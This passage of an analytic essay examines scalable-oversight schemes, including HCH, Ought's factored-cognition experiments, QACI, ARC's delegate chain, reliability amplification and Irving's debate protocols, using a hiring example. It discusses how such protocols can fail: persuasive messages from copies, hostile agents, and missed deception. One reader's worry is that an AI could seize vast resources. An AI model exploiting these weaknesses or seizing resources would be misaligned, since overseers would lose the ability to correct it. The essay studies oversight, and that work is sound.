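| Question to another copy | How much would the call harm the applicant, from 0 to 10? | Would the applicant have a fair complaint if somebody called? |
| Answer | 3 | Yes |
| Final answer | Call | Don't call |

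Martin can believe all four answers at once: the call would be useful, it would probably do Eve little harm, she would be right to resent it, and the firm could manage without it. No copy has made a mistake. The person, his starting state and the time limit are the same in both trees, so whether the firm makes the call depends only on the manual.

The form of the copies' answers also matters. If the copy who scored the harm at 3 can add a note that Eve would be right to object, the Martin at the top may stop and reconsider. If the copy can return only a number, the Martin at the top won't see that thought. Martin could try asking HCH which manual to use, but the copies who answer that question need instructions too.

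*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* makes a related criticism of current oversight protocols, which assume that a single human can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. Experts still disagree on some subtasks, such as how far a particular experiment bears on whether an AI system is scheming. The paper argues that splitting a task is still useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole. In Martin's case the parts are easier to judge, but combining them is hard.

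### A billion days, one day at a time

The same cousin_it asked Christiano to imagine a limited version of HCH in which each human can think for one day and make ten queries to the next level, with ten levels in all. What was the hardest problem it could solve? The number of people in such a tree is

1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111

so it does about 1.1 billion person-days of work, or roughly three million years. Christiano guessed that it might be enough to "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if copies could also pass on pointers, which refer to a piece of data without the copy having to read it. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The questioner was unsure, because a day isn't long enough for one person to become fluent even in calculus, and asked what people at each level would actually do all day.

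Although the tree uses 1.1 billion days in total, each copy has only one. No copy can learn a subject that takes a month, so the understanding has to exist in notes and in the way the copies divide the work. This may be possible for physics, where copies can check one another's derivations, but it is harder to picture for some changes in values. For example, a manager might come to think differently about career gaps over several years of working with people who have had them. The copies could collect every argument for changing his mind, but none of them could spend years working with those people.

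Anyone who proposes to idealise a person by giving him "more time" needs to specify whether he gets longer to think himself or more copies who each get a short time, because the two could lead to different answers. HCH provides only more copies, unless the designer also raises each copy's time limit, t.

### How Ought set the limits

Ought's taxonomy treats these choices as engineering problems. In it, each human worker gets 15 minutes and the whole procedure gets a fixed number of calls. A worker who asks a sub-question decides how many of the remaining calls can go towards answering it, and any unused calls are returned. If the calls run in sequence instead of in a tree, each worker leaves notes for the next, who has to read them within their own 15 minutes.

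A time limit is hard to apply once a worker delegates. If the clock keeps running while she waits for replies, the whole tree has to finish within her 15 minutes. If it stops, a real person goes on thinking without using up her time. Ought preferred to stop the clock and give the workspace to somebody else when the reply arrived, with notes in place of whatever the first worker had in mind. That person would then weigh replies to questions someone else had chosen to ask. Ought also considered making the original worker write a simple program in advance to combine the replies.

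In a question-answering tree, a mistake by the human at the top makes the overall answer wrong, however good the work below. Ought considered keeping every workspace open so that later workers could correct mistakes, but this requires a way to choose which workspace gets attention next. Ought also warned that the whole computation might go wrong without anyone noticing, even if every worker acts sensibly on what she can see.

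### What happened when people tried it

Ought (2018) reported on early experiments with human participants. In seven one-hour sessions, groups of seven to ten people from organisations such as OpenAI worked mostly on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. An app called Mosaic showed each person one small part of the problem, usually for 90 seconds. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few.

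Ought concluded that the 90-second limit forced people to divide the work but also made them frantic, which might make the problem harder than necessary. It became more optimistic about limiting how much each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters of each. It also found that participants needed shared norms, for instance on whether to use all the time their part of the tree had left or return time they couldn't use well. Participants proposed rules, but the groups did not yet follow any consistently. On whether factored cognition works, Ought said only that it seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard."

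A parallel experiment, Relay, limited time without requiring a tree. *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes how 103 programmers worked on 40 mathematical puzzles, each spending ten minutes before passing notes and code to a stranger. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for such a puzzle. The relay players solved four puzzles in about 48 hours of combined work. The longest chain had 41 people, and a one-line bug was still there at the end, partly because ten minutes was too short to find it in such a large problem. One participant remembered opening ten-page documents that took the whole ten minutes to read. He felt he made the most progress when a predecessor had left a clear, self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

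Goldhaber and Evans didn't rigorously compare relay players with people working alone, and the players were inexperienced at working this way. In the comments, Goldhaber and Evans said they couldn't tell whether the puzzles, the teams or the software had caused the difficulty.

Ought ran a more structured test in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from smaller claims and short quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw a single step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. The analysis covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments.

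Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the full arguments, the procedure could tell some true claims from false ones, but judges disagreed widely about individual steps, so a great deal depended on how Ought combined their answers. It picked out one judgment per step, by its rank from most doubtful to most confident, and accepted the claim only if that judgment passed a cut-off at every step. Here are the results of three combinations, all from the same judgments:

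| Judgment used for each step | Cut-off | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | All claims classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile (most doubtful) | 29% | 90% | 38% | 67% |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| Median | 75% | 60% | 25% | 55% |

Since 25 of the 49 claims were false, rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time. Ought also chose the settings after seeing the data, so the best row probably overstates how well the method works.

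Judges made some errors because they saw only short quotations. One claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats". The full review made clear that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but no short quotation showed this. With more text, judges would sometimes have given a different answer.

These experiments used different people at each step, while HCH uses copies of one person, so some of the disagreement would disappear in HCH, but only because the designer had already settled it by choosing whom to copy. Two trees, one built from copies of a generous judge and the other from copies of a suspicious judge, could each be consistent and still reach opposite verdicts.

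### What followed

Ought had planned larger trees and further tests. In a later comment on Owain Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020), Wei Dai said that the results weren't very conclusive and that he could find no newer ones. In a public question-and-answer session in 2022, Ought said that choosing the right task had been about as hard as choosing the right mechanism, and that when an experiment failed it was difficult to know which of the two had caused the failure. It said the findings seemed "brittle and highly dependent on assumptions about the task."

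By then Ought was building Elicit, an AI research assistant that applies factored cognition with language models in place of human workers. For example, such a system might split the question of whether a study was double-blind into whether the participants and the researchers knew who was getting the treatment, and then into narrower questions, such as whether a given paragraph mentions a placebo. Ought called the programs that describe these breakdowns "recipes", and they are similar to Alice's manual. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) noted that the system could also split questions itself as it runs. Ought then spun Elicit off as a separate company and transferred most of its staff there (Ought 2023).

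Other researchers have since tested arrangements in which an AI system splits a task and people help with the parts. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the instructions for splitting had an unintended effect on items that required detecting deception. The subtasks covered the topic of a conversation but not whether the assistant in it was behaving suspiciously, and every deception item was answered incorrectly. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell by 41.7 percentage points to 8.3%. In some logic puzzles, the AI system translated each character's statement into formal logic but left out the step of solving the puzzle.

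Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, adapted the method so that the model had to explain how each subtask served the overall purpose. Across 3,957 safety-related questions, groups of three drawn from 416 raters were 64.5% accurate with the subtasks and 62.5% accurate without them. With the subtasks, the groups did 11.5 points better on questions the AI model got right by itself, but their accuracy on questions it got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, so they corrected fewer of its errors. On one of the eight datasets, the model had already filled in answers to 96% of the subtasks, and raters mostly reviewed its work. The comparison is observational, and neither experiment tests a tree of human copies. But both show how much the result depends on the splitting, even when the people answering the parts are doing their best.

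### Whether instructions can cover unforeseen cases

A manual works only if it covers the questions that arise, and John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues from experience of real bureaucracies that it won't. Bosses and legislators can't write instructions that settle every strange case, so subordinates and judges constantly have to use their own discretion. He thinks optimism about HCH comes from confusion about why large organisations fail. Good ways of dividing a new problem are scarce, and someone who lacks background knowledge often can't tell which expert to believe. Extra workers don't make up for that missing knowledge, because the person at the top needs it to judge whom to ask. Government intelligence services, which exist largely to inform the person in charge, seem to him no less dysfunctional than other bureaucracies.

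Wei Dai, though sceptical of HCH, doubted that the comparison with organisations carries over. People in organisations have different interests and their time is expensive, while HCH has unlimited copies of one person, who presumably share the same goals. Wentworth answered that startups of around 20 people had plenty of coordination problems even though almost everyone wanted the same thing. He also described a failure that needs no bad intentions, in which a copy deep in the tree ignores its task and sends back an urgent, persuasive message for the person at the top. If each copy passes on whatever it finds most compelling, the person at the top receives the messages that copies are most likely to pass on, whether or not they are true.

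A commenter who defended HCH argued that a careful person would send a hard question whole to something like a scientific community of copies, rather than splitting it straight away. The community would have rival teams, critics and repeated checks for misunderstanding, and over 99% of the work could go into avoiding mistakes. In the commenter's view, the system includes a human precisely because no complete list of instructions exists. Wentworth replied that if the humans don't know in advance which questions they need to ask, watching the system run won't reveal that they have missed one.

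I find Wentworth's last point strong when nobody can check the answer, but the defender is right that discretion handles many surprises that a fixed rule would not.

Suppose a copy of Martin learns that Eve left her former employer after reporting a fraud there. Neither of his manuals mentions such a case. If he uses his own discretion, his answer depends on how the question was presented to him, how many minutes he has left and how his morning has gone. If Alice's team adds a rule, his answer depends on the conditions under which the team wrote it.

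## First view: choose good conditions and ask there

If Martin's answer about the fraud depends on the state he is in, the most direct response is to choose that state carefully. A designer specifies good conditions, such as a full night's sleep, the relevant documents, a prudent temperament and as much time as the question needs, and uses the answer Martin would give under them. In the earlier notation, the designer fixes one context c* and takes H(q, c*) as the target.

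Decent conditions are much better than bad ones, but the designer gains little from refining them further, because Martin can make up for what the designer forgot. Suppose one designer gives him a free afternoon and another gives him a week. Either way he has time, as he didn't on his busy morning, to notice that he is hunting for reasons to reject Eve, put the question to himself the other way round, and phone her about the gap. If he realises he knows nothing about her former employer, he can look it up.

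Experiments support part of this view. When Tversky and Kahneman showed people the totals for their pairs of gambles, everyone chose the better pair, but real money and reminders didn't stop Lichtenstein and Slovic's students from reversing their preferences. The overseer probably also needs to know about framing effects and look out for them.

### Colour in standard light

Definitions of colour raise a similar problem. On one philosophical account, a thing is red if it looks red to ordinary observers in standard conditions, so somebody has to decide which conditions are standard. The International Commission on Illumination defines a standard light, D65, that approximates average daylight. Printers usually judge proofs under a yellower light, D50, and nothing about redness itself gives a reason to prefer either one.

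The commission could not sensibly have chosen a sodium street lamp, though, because cars of many different colours look the same under its yellow light. Anyone can confirm this by counting how many paint samples an observer can tell apart under each lamp, without first agreeing on what colour the samples are. The choice of daylight is therefore a convention, but it isn't arbitrary, because the reason for it doesn't depend on which colours the observer then reports. The afternoon and the week are both reasonable choices, like D65 and D50, while the busy morning is a poor one, like the street lamp.

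Two fabrics can match under a D65 lamp and differ under a D50 lamp, so whether they count as the same colour depends on which lamp is standard. Eve is one point below the cut-off, and whether she gets an interview may likewise depend on which conditions are chosen as standard. A shop and its customer can simply agree on a lamp, but Eve may reasonably want a better reason than convention for losing an interview.

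On the account of colour above, a tomato that looks red in standard light is red by definition. But most people would say that a rested and informed Martin could still be wrong about Eve. A designer who agrees has to treat good conditions as making Martin's answer more reliable, not correct by definition.

### A simulation, a single day and a chain of delegates

Arbital's definition of utility mentions an idealised process of reflection without describing it. Three proposals describe such a process, and they specify its conditions in different ways.

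Christiano's 2012 formalisation puts the person in a simulation. It starts from a formal description of a particular human, which might come from neuroscience or from a model fitted to observations of that human. The simulated person lives in a virtual environment with a very powerful computer and can think for an extremely long time. The values the person eventually settles on become the AI's goal. The AI only has to reason about what the simulation would produce, without running it. One reader worried that an AI that found this reasoning too hard might seize vast resources to run the simulation.

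Christiano thought that researchers facing a possible catastrophe should concentrate on surviving it and leave the philosophy to someone with more time. He had defined the goal precisely enough for people to raise concrete objections, and he later raised two himself. The first was that an AI might not be able to reason about such an abstract calculation. The second was that the simulated people would live so differently from real ones that they might reach bad conclusions, or at least conclusions unlike ours. This second objection is a problem for anyone who equates good conditions with ample time.

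Tamsin Leake's *question-answer counterfactual interval*, or QACI, uses a real interval in which a person receives a file containing a question and, perhaps a day later, saves a file containing an answer. The AI's goal depends on what the person would have saved if the first file had contained a different question. The designers can make sure that the person sleeps well the night before, so they don't have to define "rested" mathematically.

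They do have to define, in mathematics, which files they mean. In *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, a function splits a possible world w into a piece of data and everything else, and provides a way to put other data in its place. If q is the original question and q′ a new one, then roughly

QACI(q′) = the answer file in the world that results from replacing q with q′ in w

Most ways of splitting up a world give useless results when applied to other worlds. The hope is that a way of finding the question and a way of finding the answer will work together often enough for the useful results to outweigh the useless ones. Leake and Persson give a fuller mathematical version in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, which they believe has most of the critical details in place.

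One day is not much time, but an answer can include notes and a further question for another run of the same interval. As in HCH, every run starts from the same state, so a bad mood that morning affects all of them. The scheme also depends heavily on who is chosen. Orthogonal, the research group where Leake and Persson did this work, acknowledges in a reply in a discussion of *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change* that if the people in the interval were trying to maximise the number of diamonds, the AI would do so too.

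The third proposal comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded. The proposal assumes that researchers have built an AI that honestly answers questions people can understand about the futures it predicts. Martin can judge whether he would trust the person he will be tomorrow, even though nobody alive can judge whether the far future is good.

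The procedure starts with Martin as he is now. From all the futures the AI is considering, he picks the person he would most like to delegate his judgment to, called H₁. By default this is himself in 24 hours' time. If tomorrow's Martin has eaten in one future and missed a meal in another, he will probably pick the one who has eaten. He can also pick someone wiser, or a machine. H₁ then picks H₂, H₂ picks H₃ and so on, with the AI predicting each choice. After many steps, the AI takes the action it predicts the last delegate would like best. Because the future is uncertain, each delegate actually chooses among probability distributions over successors. ARC leaves open how to combine their views.

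The AI doesn't need to know in any detail what the last delegate will think. It can keep people safe, gain resources and influence on their behalf, and wait for them to work out what they want. In a discussion of *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, an ARC researcher writes that AI should give people time and safety for this. The researcher says that every proposal they had seen for replacing human deliberation, instead of helping it, seemed really bad.

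This version avoids Christiano's second objection to his earlier version, because the delegates are meant to be people who could really exist, living ordinary lives under an AI's protection. But a reader asked how the AI would get an opinion about what to do today from a distant delegate, who would be busy with their own life. A copy of the delegate in a virtual environment would know that it wasn't in the real world. Christiano replied that, ideally, the AI would ask delegates only about their own futures. But he admitted that a delegate who discovers a mistake in their own past may not want to report it, because they would never have existed in the corrected history.

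### Anthropic's good person

The AI company Anthropic appeals to imagined human judgment more loosely. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its AI model, Claude. Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, and compares this to trusting experienced senior professionals to do more than follow a checklist.

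Anthropic wants Claude to help people as a good person would. It also asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight during the current period of AI development. One reason it gives is that this is "what a good person would do if they were in Claude’s position".

Unlike the three formal targets, this appeal specifies no particular person or elicitation context, so Claude has to work out for itself what the good person would do. It mostly idealises the person's character, whereas Christiano and Leake mostly specify the person's circumstances.

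Anthropic also has Claude give human oversight priority over broader ethics, even when Claude is confident in its reasoning, because training is imperfect and might have given it harmful values. The designers of a formal target may likewise have chosen the wrong person or the wrong day to ask, so they have good reason to keep some means of correcting the target.

### How good the overseer has to be

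All these proposals need an overseer who can catch mistakes. A reader of Christiano's 2012 essay observed that a village fool would fail in the simulation, and asked how anyone could be confident that a reasonably intelligent person would succeed.

Irving and Askell make a related conjecture that debate may work when judges are above some threshold of quality and fail when they are below it. If this is right, designers could select and train judges to be safely above the threshold, and then worry much less about the remaining differences between them.

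A simple model, which is not Irving and Askell's, shows how such a threshold could arise. Suppose an overseer holds e mistaken beliefs. In each round of reflection he corrects a fraction f of them, each existing mistake leads him into g new ones on average, and n more arrive from elsewhere. After a round he has

e′ = (1 − f + g)e + n

With f = 0.3, g = 0.1 and n = 2, the number of mistakes approaches n/(f − g) = 10. An overseer who starts with 5 mistakes and one who starts with 50 both have about 10 after 20 rounds. When f is less than g, giving the overseer more time makes him worse. If f and g swap values, for example, the first overseer has about 565 mistakes after 20 rounds and the second about 2,290.

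A defender of stipulated conditions hopes for the first case, because the starting point soon stops mattering. But the model tracks only the number of mistakes. Two overseers could end up with ten each and still disagree about Eve because they made different ones. The model also assumes that an overseer can recognise a mistake when he looks at it again. That is usually true for sums and dates, but much less clearly true for values. So finding a threshold in debates about facts would not show that one exists for moral questions.

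### The values hidden in "good conditions"

A designer can measure rest in hours of sleep, but calling Martin prudent means approving of how he weighs risks. Even "informed" involves a value judgment. Suppose Eve spent part of the gap in her résumé in hospital. Knowing this would help Martin understand the gap, but many people think an employer has no right to know it. Whether an ideally informed Martin knows it therefore depends on one's view of medical privacy.

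Defining good conditions as whichever ones lead to the right answer doesn't help a designer. The philosopher Crispin Wright (1992), in *Truth and Objectivity*, explains why such "whatever it takes" definitions are empty. They make it trivially true that people in good conditions answer correctly, so a designer learns nothing about which conditions to choose.

The defender's best reply is that value judgments are harmless when there are good independent reasons for them. Sleep helps Martin remember what he has read, whichever way he then decides. But some conditions affect the answer more directly. If Martin is calm, he may see little harm in secretly calling Eve's former employer, but if he has just been angry on someone else's behalf, he may see at once why she would resent it. Calm people often reason more carefully, but anger can help people notice an injustice. A designer has no test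 comparable to counting paint samples for deciding which state is better.

ARC suggests a more neutral standard, which is to keep people, where possible, in the conditions to which they are adapted. *Eliciting latent knowledge* imagines that people can think properly only in a certain kind of air, and that any other mixture slowly drives them mad without anyone noticing. If the AI considered many possible atmospheres and trusted the conclusion people reached in most of them, it would trust the judgment of people who had gone mad. The conditions to which people are adapted are not necessarily those that would arise if nobody intervened, because an adversary might have arranged those.

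This standard rules out strange air and counts against leaving someone in a simulation for an extremely long time. It helps less with Martin, because people are adapted to quarrels and gossip as well as to sleep. It also conflicts with idealisation, which gives people more time and information than anyone has ever had. A cautious designer could make these changes slowly, as ARC suggests for other changes to people's surroundings, but would still have to decide which were improvements.

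### Asking which conditions are good

The designer could leave that decision to Martin, but his answer would depend on the conditions he was in when asked. In a hurry, he might think two minutes was plenty. F(c) stands for the conditions he would recommend when asked in context c. The designer can start from c₀, move to F(c₀), then ask again there and move to F(F(c₀)), but somebody still has to choose c₀, however many times this is repeated.

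A defender of this view can reply that every view needs a starting point, and that we don't need to consult Martin to know that sleep is better than exhaustion. That reply is enough for the uncontroversial conditions. For the others, the defender can argue that many starting points may lead to the same result.

For example, suppose Martin is given t hours to consider how long he should have, and he always recommends 10 + t/2 hours. Starting from 2 hours, he recommends 11, then 15.5, then 17.75. Starting from 60, he recommends 40, then 30, then 25. Both sequences approach 20 hours. The designer's first guess doesn't affect this limit, because each step halves the gap between any two starting points. Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees a single end point whenever every step shrinks all such gaps by at least some fixed proportion (given some technical conditions).

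Martin's recommendations may not behave like this. If he recommends calm when he is calm and indignation when he is indignant, there are two stable end points, and which one he reaches depends on the designer's first choice. A defender who counts only sensible starting points needs some way to identify them. Even if every sequence ended in the same place, that place could be a mistake. Whether reflection brings real people's answers together is an empirical question, and some philosophers think that several end points would be equally good.

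ARC's chain of delegates faces the same difficulty, since each person chooses the next in whatever circumstances they happen to be in. *Eliciting latent knowledge* accepts that small errors at each step could send the chain off course, but replies that ordinary life already carries this risk, because people's daily choices affect what kind of people they become. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the AI creates the problem, but it doesn't make the risk small. If each daily handover had a 1 in 1,000 chance of permanently losing something important, the chain would have about a 37% chance of avoiding such a loss for 1,000 days, and less than a 3% chance of avoiding one for ten years. The odds are much better if later delegates can recover what earlier ones lost, but for that they must be above something like Irving and Askell's threshold.

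The reply also assumes that nobody is interfering with the starting point. ARC imagines a man who watches a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips. Five years later he decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes his time to making them, and nothing looks wrong to him at any stage. ARC tentatively suggests comparing him with the versions of himself who saw other advertisements, almost all of whom think a world full of paperclips would be pretty bad. This works because most of the versions haven't been manipulated into wanting paperclips. In the case of the atmosphere, the sane person is in the minority, so the AI would need some other reason to listen to him.

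## Second view: ask many times and combine the answers

A designer who can't find one best moment to ask Martin can ask him at many moments and combine his answers. On this view, Martin has a distribution of answers about Eve rather than a single one, and the AI system's target should be a statistic of that distribution, such as the majority answer or the average.

This protects Eve from bad luck. Like the people in Boerstler and colleagues' study, Martin sometimes departs from his usual answer, so a system that asks him once may catch him on an unusual day. Suppose that one in five of his answers is a slip, and that the slips are independent of one another. The majority of three answers is then wrong about 10% of the time. The majority of 11 is wrong only if at least six are slips, which has probability

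Σ C(11, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(11−k) ≈ 0.012, summing over k from 6 to 11

or about 1.2%. The proportions are useful as well. If Martin favours an interview 52 times in 100, the designer knows that the case is close, which a single yes would have hidden.

### Three agents and a vote

In 2016 Christiano developed a version of this idea for systems built from many copies of a weaker agent. Suppose ten copies each fail 1% of the time, and a single failure spoils the result. The result is bad almost 10% of the time, and adding more levels of copies raises the failure rate further. Christiano's remedy, *reliability amplification*, combines several copies of an agent that usually behaves well into one that behaves well more often.

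He models the unreliable agent as well-intentioned with probability 1 − ε and hostile with probability ε. The procedure draws three agents, lets them talk, and has each one propose an action. Each agent then approves whichever proposals it finds acceptable, and the procedure picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

With ε at 1%, two or more of the three agents are hostile about 0.03% of the time, which is rare enough to ignore. Exactly one is hostile about 2.9% of the time. If the two good agents can't tell its proposal from their own, the group adopts it in a third of those cases and still fails about 1% of the time, no better than one agent acting alone. If the group adopts it in only a tenth of those cases, the failure rate drops to about 0.3%. The group therefore does better than a single agent only if good agents can recognise a good proposal at better than chance.

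Engineers run important calculations three times and take the majority result. This works because a calculation has one right result, so the working copies agree. But three copies of Martin deciding what to ask Eve at an interview could come up with three different good questions. Christiano imagines an agent that picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If the copies with good answers can't agree on one, no vote can bring the failure rate below 1%.

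Plans with several steps are harder still. If each Martin has his own plan for filling the vacancy, a vote on the first step commits the group to one Martin's plan, and the others may not know how to continue it if he fails later. Christiano's agents would have to build a shared plan that any of them could take over. Arguing would also leave them less time to think. The scheme breaks down if the hostile agent is much cleverer than the other two.

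Christiano's mixture also makes failure equally likely whatever the question. If a particular question makes most copies fail, the vote makes failure more likely.

### A judge whose replies are random

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate that uses the whole distribution of human replies. One AI debater, the defender, works through a long task in which some steps depend on human judgment. At each of these steps, the defender states the probability that a person would answer yes. The two debaters then jointly generate a random number, which neither controls, to turn the probability into a yes or no, and the defender continues from that answer. The other debater, the critic, can stop the debate at any step to challenge the stated probability. People answer the question only if the critic does this, and they answer it many times. The defender wins if the share of yes answers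 is close enough to the probability it stated.

In their example, the task is to review the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The defender leaves out one study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If the critic objects, human raters examine the study, and the defender wins if about 75% of them see the flaw. So the defender only needs to predict how many people would see a flaw, not whether the study has one. But the raters' answers may depend on whether they are asked if the study "contains a clear flaw" or if it is "sound enough to include", and the defender could be right about one wording and wrong about the other.

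Small inaccuracies can add up over a long task, so the method requires a stability condition. Call the task M and the human oracle O, and let O′ be any other oracle. The task is *K-Lipschitz* at O if, for every input,

|P(M ends in yes with O) − P(M ends in yes with O′)| < K × (largest difference between O and O′ on any question)

In other words, if no human answer shifts by more than one percentage point, the result shifts by less than K points. The number of human answers needed to settle a dispute grows with K², so for a task of T steps the method saves work only if K is much smaller than √T. With K = 1, the constants in the published protocol imply around 20 million answers per dispute. Those constants are there to make the proof work, and the theorem is about how the amount of work grows as tasks get longer.

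Framing effects are often too big for this condition to help much. Switching between Tversky and Kahneman's two descriptions of the disease programmes changed the share of people who chose the certain option by 50 points. With K = 2, the condition would allow the final result to move by up to 100 points, the full range. McDonald and colleagues' corrected average for moral judgments is 11 points, which could still move the result by up to 22 points, enough to turn a 60% chance of yes into 38%.

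Taking a majority vote also raises K. When opinion is evenly split, a shift of one percentage point in the probability of each answer shifts the probability of the majority verdict by about eight points if there are 101 answers, and by about twice as much if there are four times as many. Collecting more answers to remove random variation therefore makes the verdict more sensitive to anything that shifts them all in the same direction.

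### Sixty per cent one way, forty the other

Suppose Martin favours interviewing Eve 60% of the time when the colleague asks whether to turn her down, and 40% when the colleague asks whether to interview her. If the colleague asks once, the wording changes her chance of an interview by 20 points. If the colleague takes the majority of 11 answers, the difference grows to about 51 points. With 101 answers, her chance is about 98% under one wording and 2% under the other, so voting has made the systematic shift almost five times as large.

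The obvious repair is to use both wordings. If a share w of the answers comes from asking whether to turn Eve down, the chance that any one answer favours an interview is

0.6w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4 + 0.2w

which is more than half exactly when w is more than half. With w = 0.6, the chance is 52%. The majority of 101 answers then favours an interview about 66% of the time, and the majority of 10,001 does so almost always. With w = 0.4, the majority of 10,001 almost never does. Once there are enough answers, Eve's interview depends entirely on which wording the designer uses more often.

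Even to use equal weights, the designer has to decide which wordings count as separate questions. Suppose the list contains "Should we turn Eve down?", "Should we reject Eve?" and "Should we interview Eve?" If each sentence gets equal weight, the negative wordings get two-thirds of the total. If the first two count as one question, they get half. The designer could instead weight each wording by how often managers use it. That gives a reason for the weights, but it makes Eve's chances depend on how people in her industry happen to talk.

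The result also depends on the rule for combining the answers. Suppose the answers favour interviewing a candidate 90%, 45% and 45% of the time under three different wordings. If the designer averages these figures, the result is 60% and she gets an interview. If the designer takes the majority answer under each wording and then counts the wordings, she doesn't get one, because two of the three majorities are against her.

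UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda on human supervision of AI, suggests giving more weight to answers that raters feel confident about, or to raters whose confidence better predicts their accuracy. This might help with slips, since people often know when they are guessing. But Lichtenstein and Slovic's students felt as strongly about the preferences they later reversed as about their other preferences, so weighting by confidence would probably not have removed those reversals.

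One clear benefit of mixing wordings is that Eve's recruiter can no longer choose the wording to suit the occasion, as long as the colleague has to draw it at random from a fixed list. Whoever writes the list can still choose wordings to suit the occasion.

### Letting the critic overrule some answers

Geoffrey Irving, who helped to invent debate, treats it as a quick way to evaluate a very large computation that uses human judgment at many points. Safety then depends partly on whether the full computation would give a safe result. Irving points out that systematic human bias can make that result unsafe even when the computation is run in full. He says this might happen in automated safety research, which many organisations plan to supervise with methods such as debate, because people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes. Adding more reviewers would not make the result safer if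 they shared that optimism.

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from 2025, Irving proposes an assumption weaker than error-free judgment. The human oracle H may be systematically wrong, but only on a small share of questions, and nobody knows which ones. If μ is a probability distribution over questions, the assumption is

P(H is wrong on x) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ

The designer then makes the debate safe against any set of errors of that size. Before the argument starts, the critic chooses a set of questions whose total probability under μ is at most ε. Whenever the debate reaches one of these questions, the critic can replace the human answer with any other. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the defender can win exactly when it has an argument that would survive errors on any ε-fraction of questions.

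The set is too large for any critic to write out, so the protocol stores a snapshot of the critic that can determine whether any given question is in the set. Resetting the snapshot after every use keeps its answers consistent, and sampling questions from μ shows whether it overrules too many. The snapshot would have to work out much of the debate in advance, which Irving thinks could be very hard. He isn't sure how to build it up gradually instead.

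### Choosing the distribution

How many answers the critic can overturn depends heavily on μ. Suppose the defender argues for interviewing Eve on the grounds that Martin would answer yes to at least 51 of 101 questions about her, and he does answer yes to 70. The critic has to overturn 20 of those answers to win. If μ gives equal probability to these 101 questions and no others, an ε of 1% allows the critic to overturn only one answer, and the argument survives. If μ gives equal probability to a million questions about hiring, the same 1% covers 10,000 of them, so the critic can overturn every answer in Eve's favour.

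Wei Dai raised this worry in a comment, using an imaginary oracle that knows whether any given computer program will ever stop running. A critic could overturn every answer relevant to one program while affecting only a tiny fraction of all programs. Dai asked whether the critic sees the question under debate before choosing which answers to overturn. In the protocol with the snapshot, it does. Dai's point, to which Irving did not reply, suggests that the protocol would reject many sound arguments about narrow topics unless μ also concentrates on the topic.

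Irving discusses two candidates for μ: the natural distribution of questions people receive, and the distribution of questions that debaters trained to play well put to people. Suppose Martin gets 1% of ordinary hiring questions wrong, and 80% of the questions that reach him in debates come from that 1%. He would satisfy the assumption under the natural distribution and still be wrong on at least 80% of the questions he gets in debates.

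Designers can learn the second distribution by observing the trained debaters, but they may not know the natural one. Even if they know which questions Martin will receive, they don't know how often he will answer correctly, so they must still assume the bound under either choice. Irving has also suggested looking for protocols that report uncertainty when a debate's questions differ too much from ordinary ones, though these would leave some questions unanswered.

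Choosing μ includes choosing how questions are worded, because μ assigns probabilities to both "Should we interview Eve?" and "Should we turn Eve down?" Those probabilities play the same role as the weights in the vote. If μ gives negatively worded questions very little total probability, Martin could be wrong about every one of them without violating the bound.

### Measuring how often people are wrong

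Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can check. Wei Dai objected that experiments can't check ε, because many of the questions we would want to ask have no known correct answers to compare with people's replies.

Irving replied that some questions can be answered more accurately with more resources, such as a team of experts with plenty of time. If designers also know μ, they can compare these answers with ordinary ones to get some idea of ε. Irving also suggested raising ε until the system stops making progress on some useful task, such as AI safety research, and then lowering it slightly. Irving said this second option "isn't amazing" but expected that designers would have to do something similar for many safety settings.

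The comparison with experts is reasonable for questions such as whether a contract contradicts itself. For the question about Eve, it assumes that a slow panel of managers is right and a hurried Martin is wrong, which brings back the first view's problem of choosing good conditions. If the panel reads the same wording as Martin, it may also share his bias, and the comparison would then underestimate ε. Setting ε by cost keeps the protection within budget, but gives designers no evidence that people's errors stay within ε.

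Comparing the answers to different wordings can partly check a claimed error rate ε without an answer key. Suppose two wordings of the same yes-or-no questions lead to opposite answers on 10% of the questions in μ. If every question has a correct answer, one of the two answers is wrong each time they differ. The error rates for the two wordings then add up to at least 10%, so at least one of them is 5% or more, and ε can't be 1% for both. Agreement wouldn't confirm that ε is 1%, because both wordings may produce the same mistake. Disagreement also doesn't show which answer is wrong.

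### Later protocols and what they ask of the human

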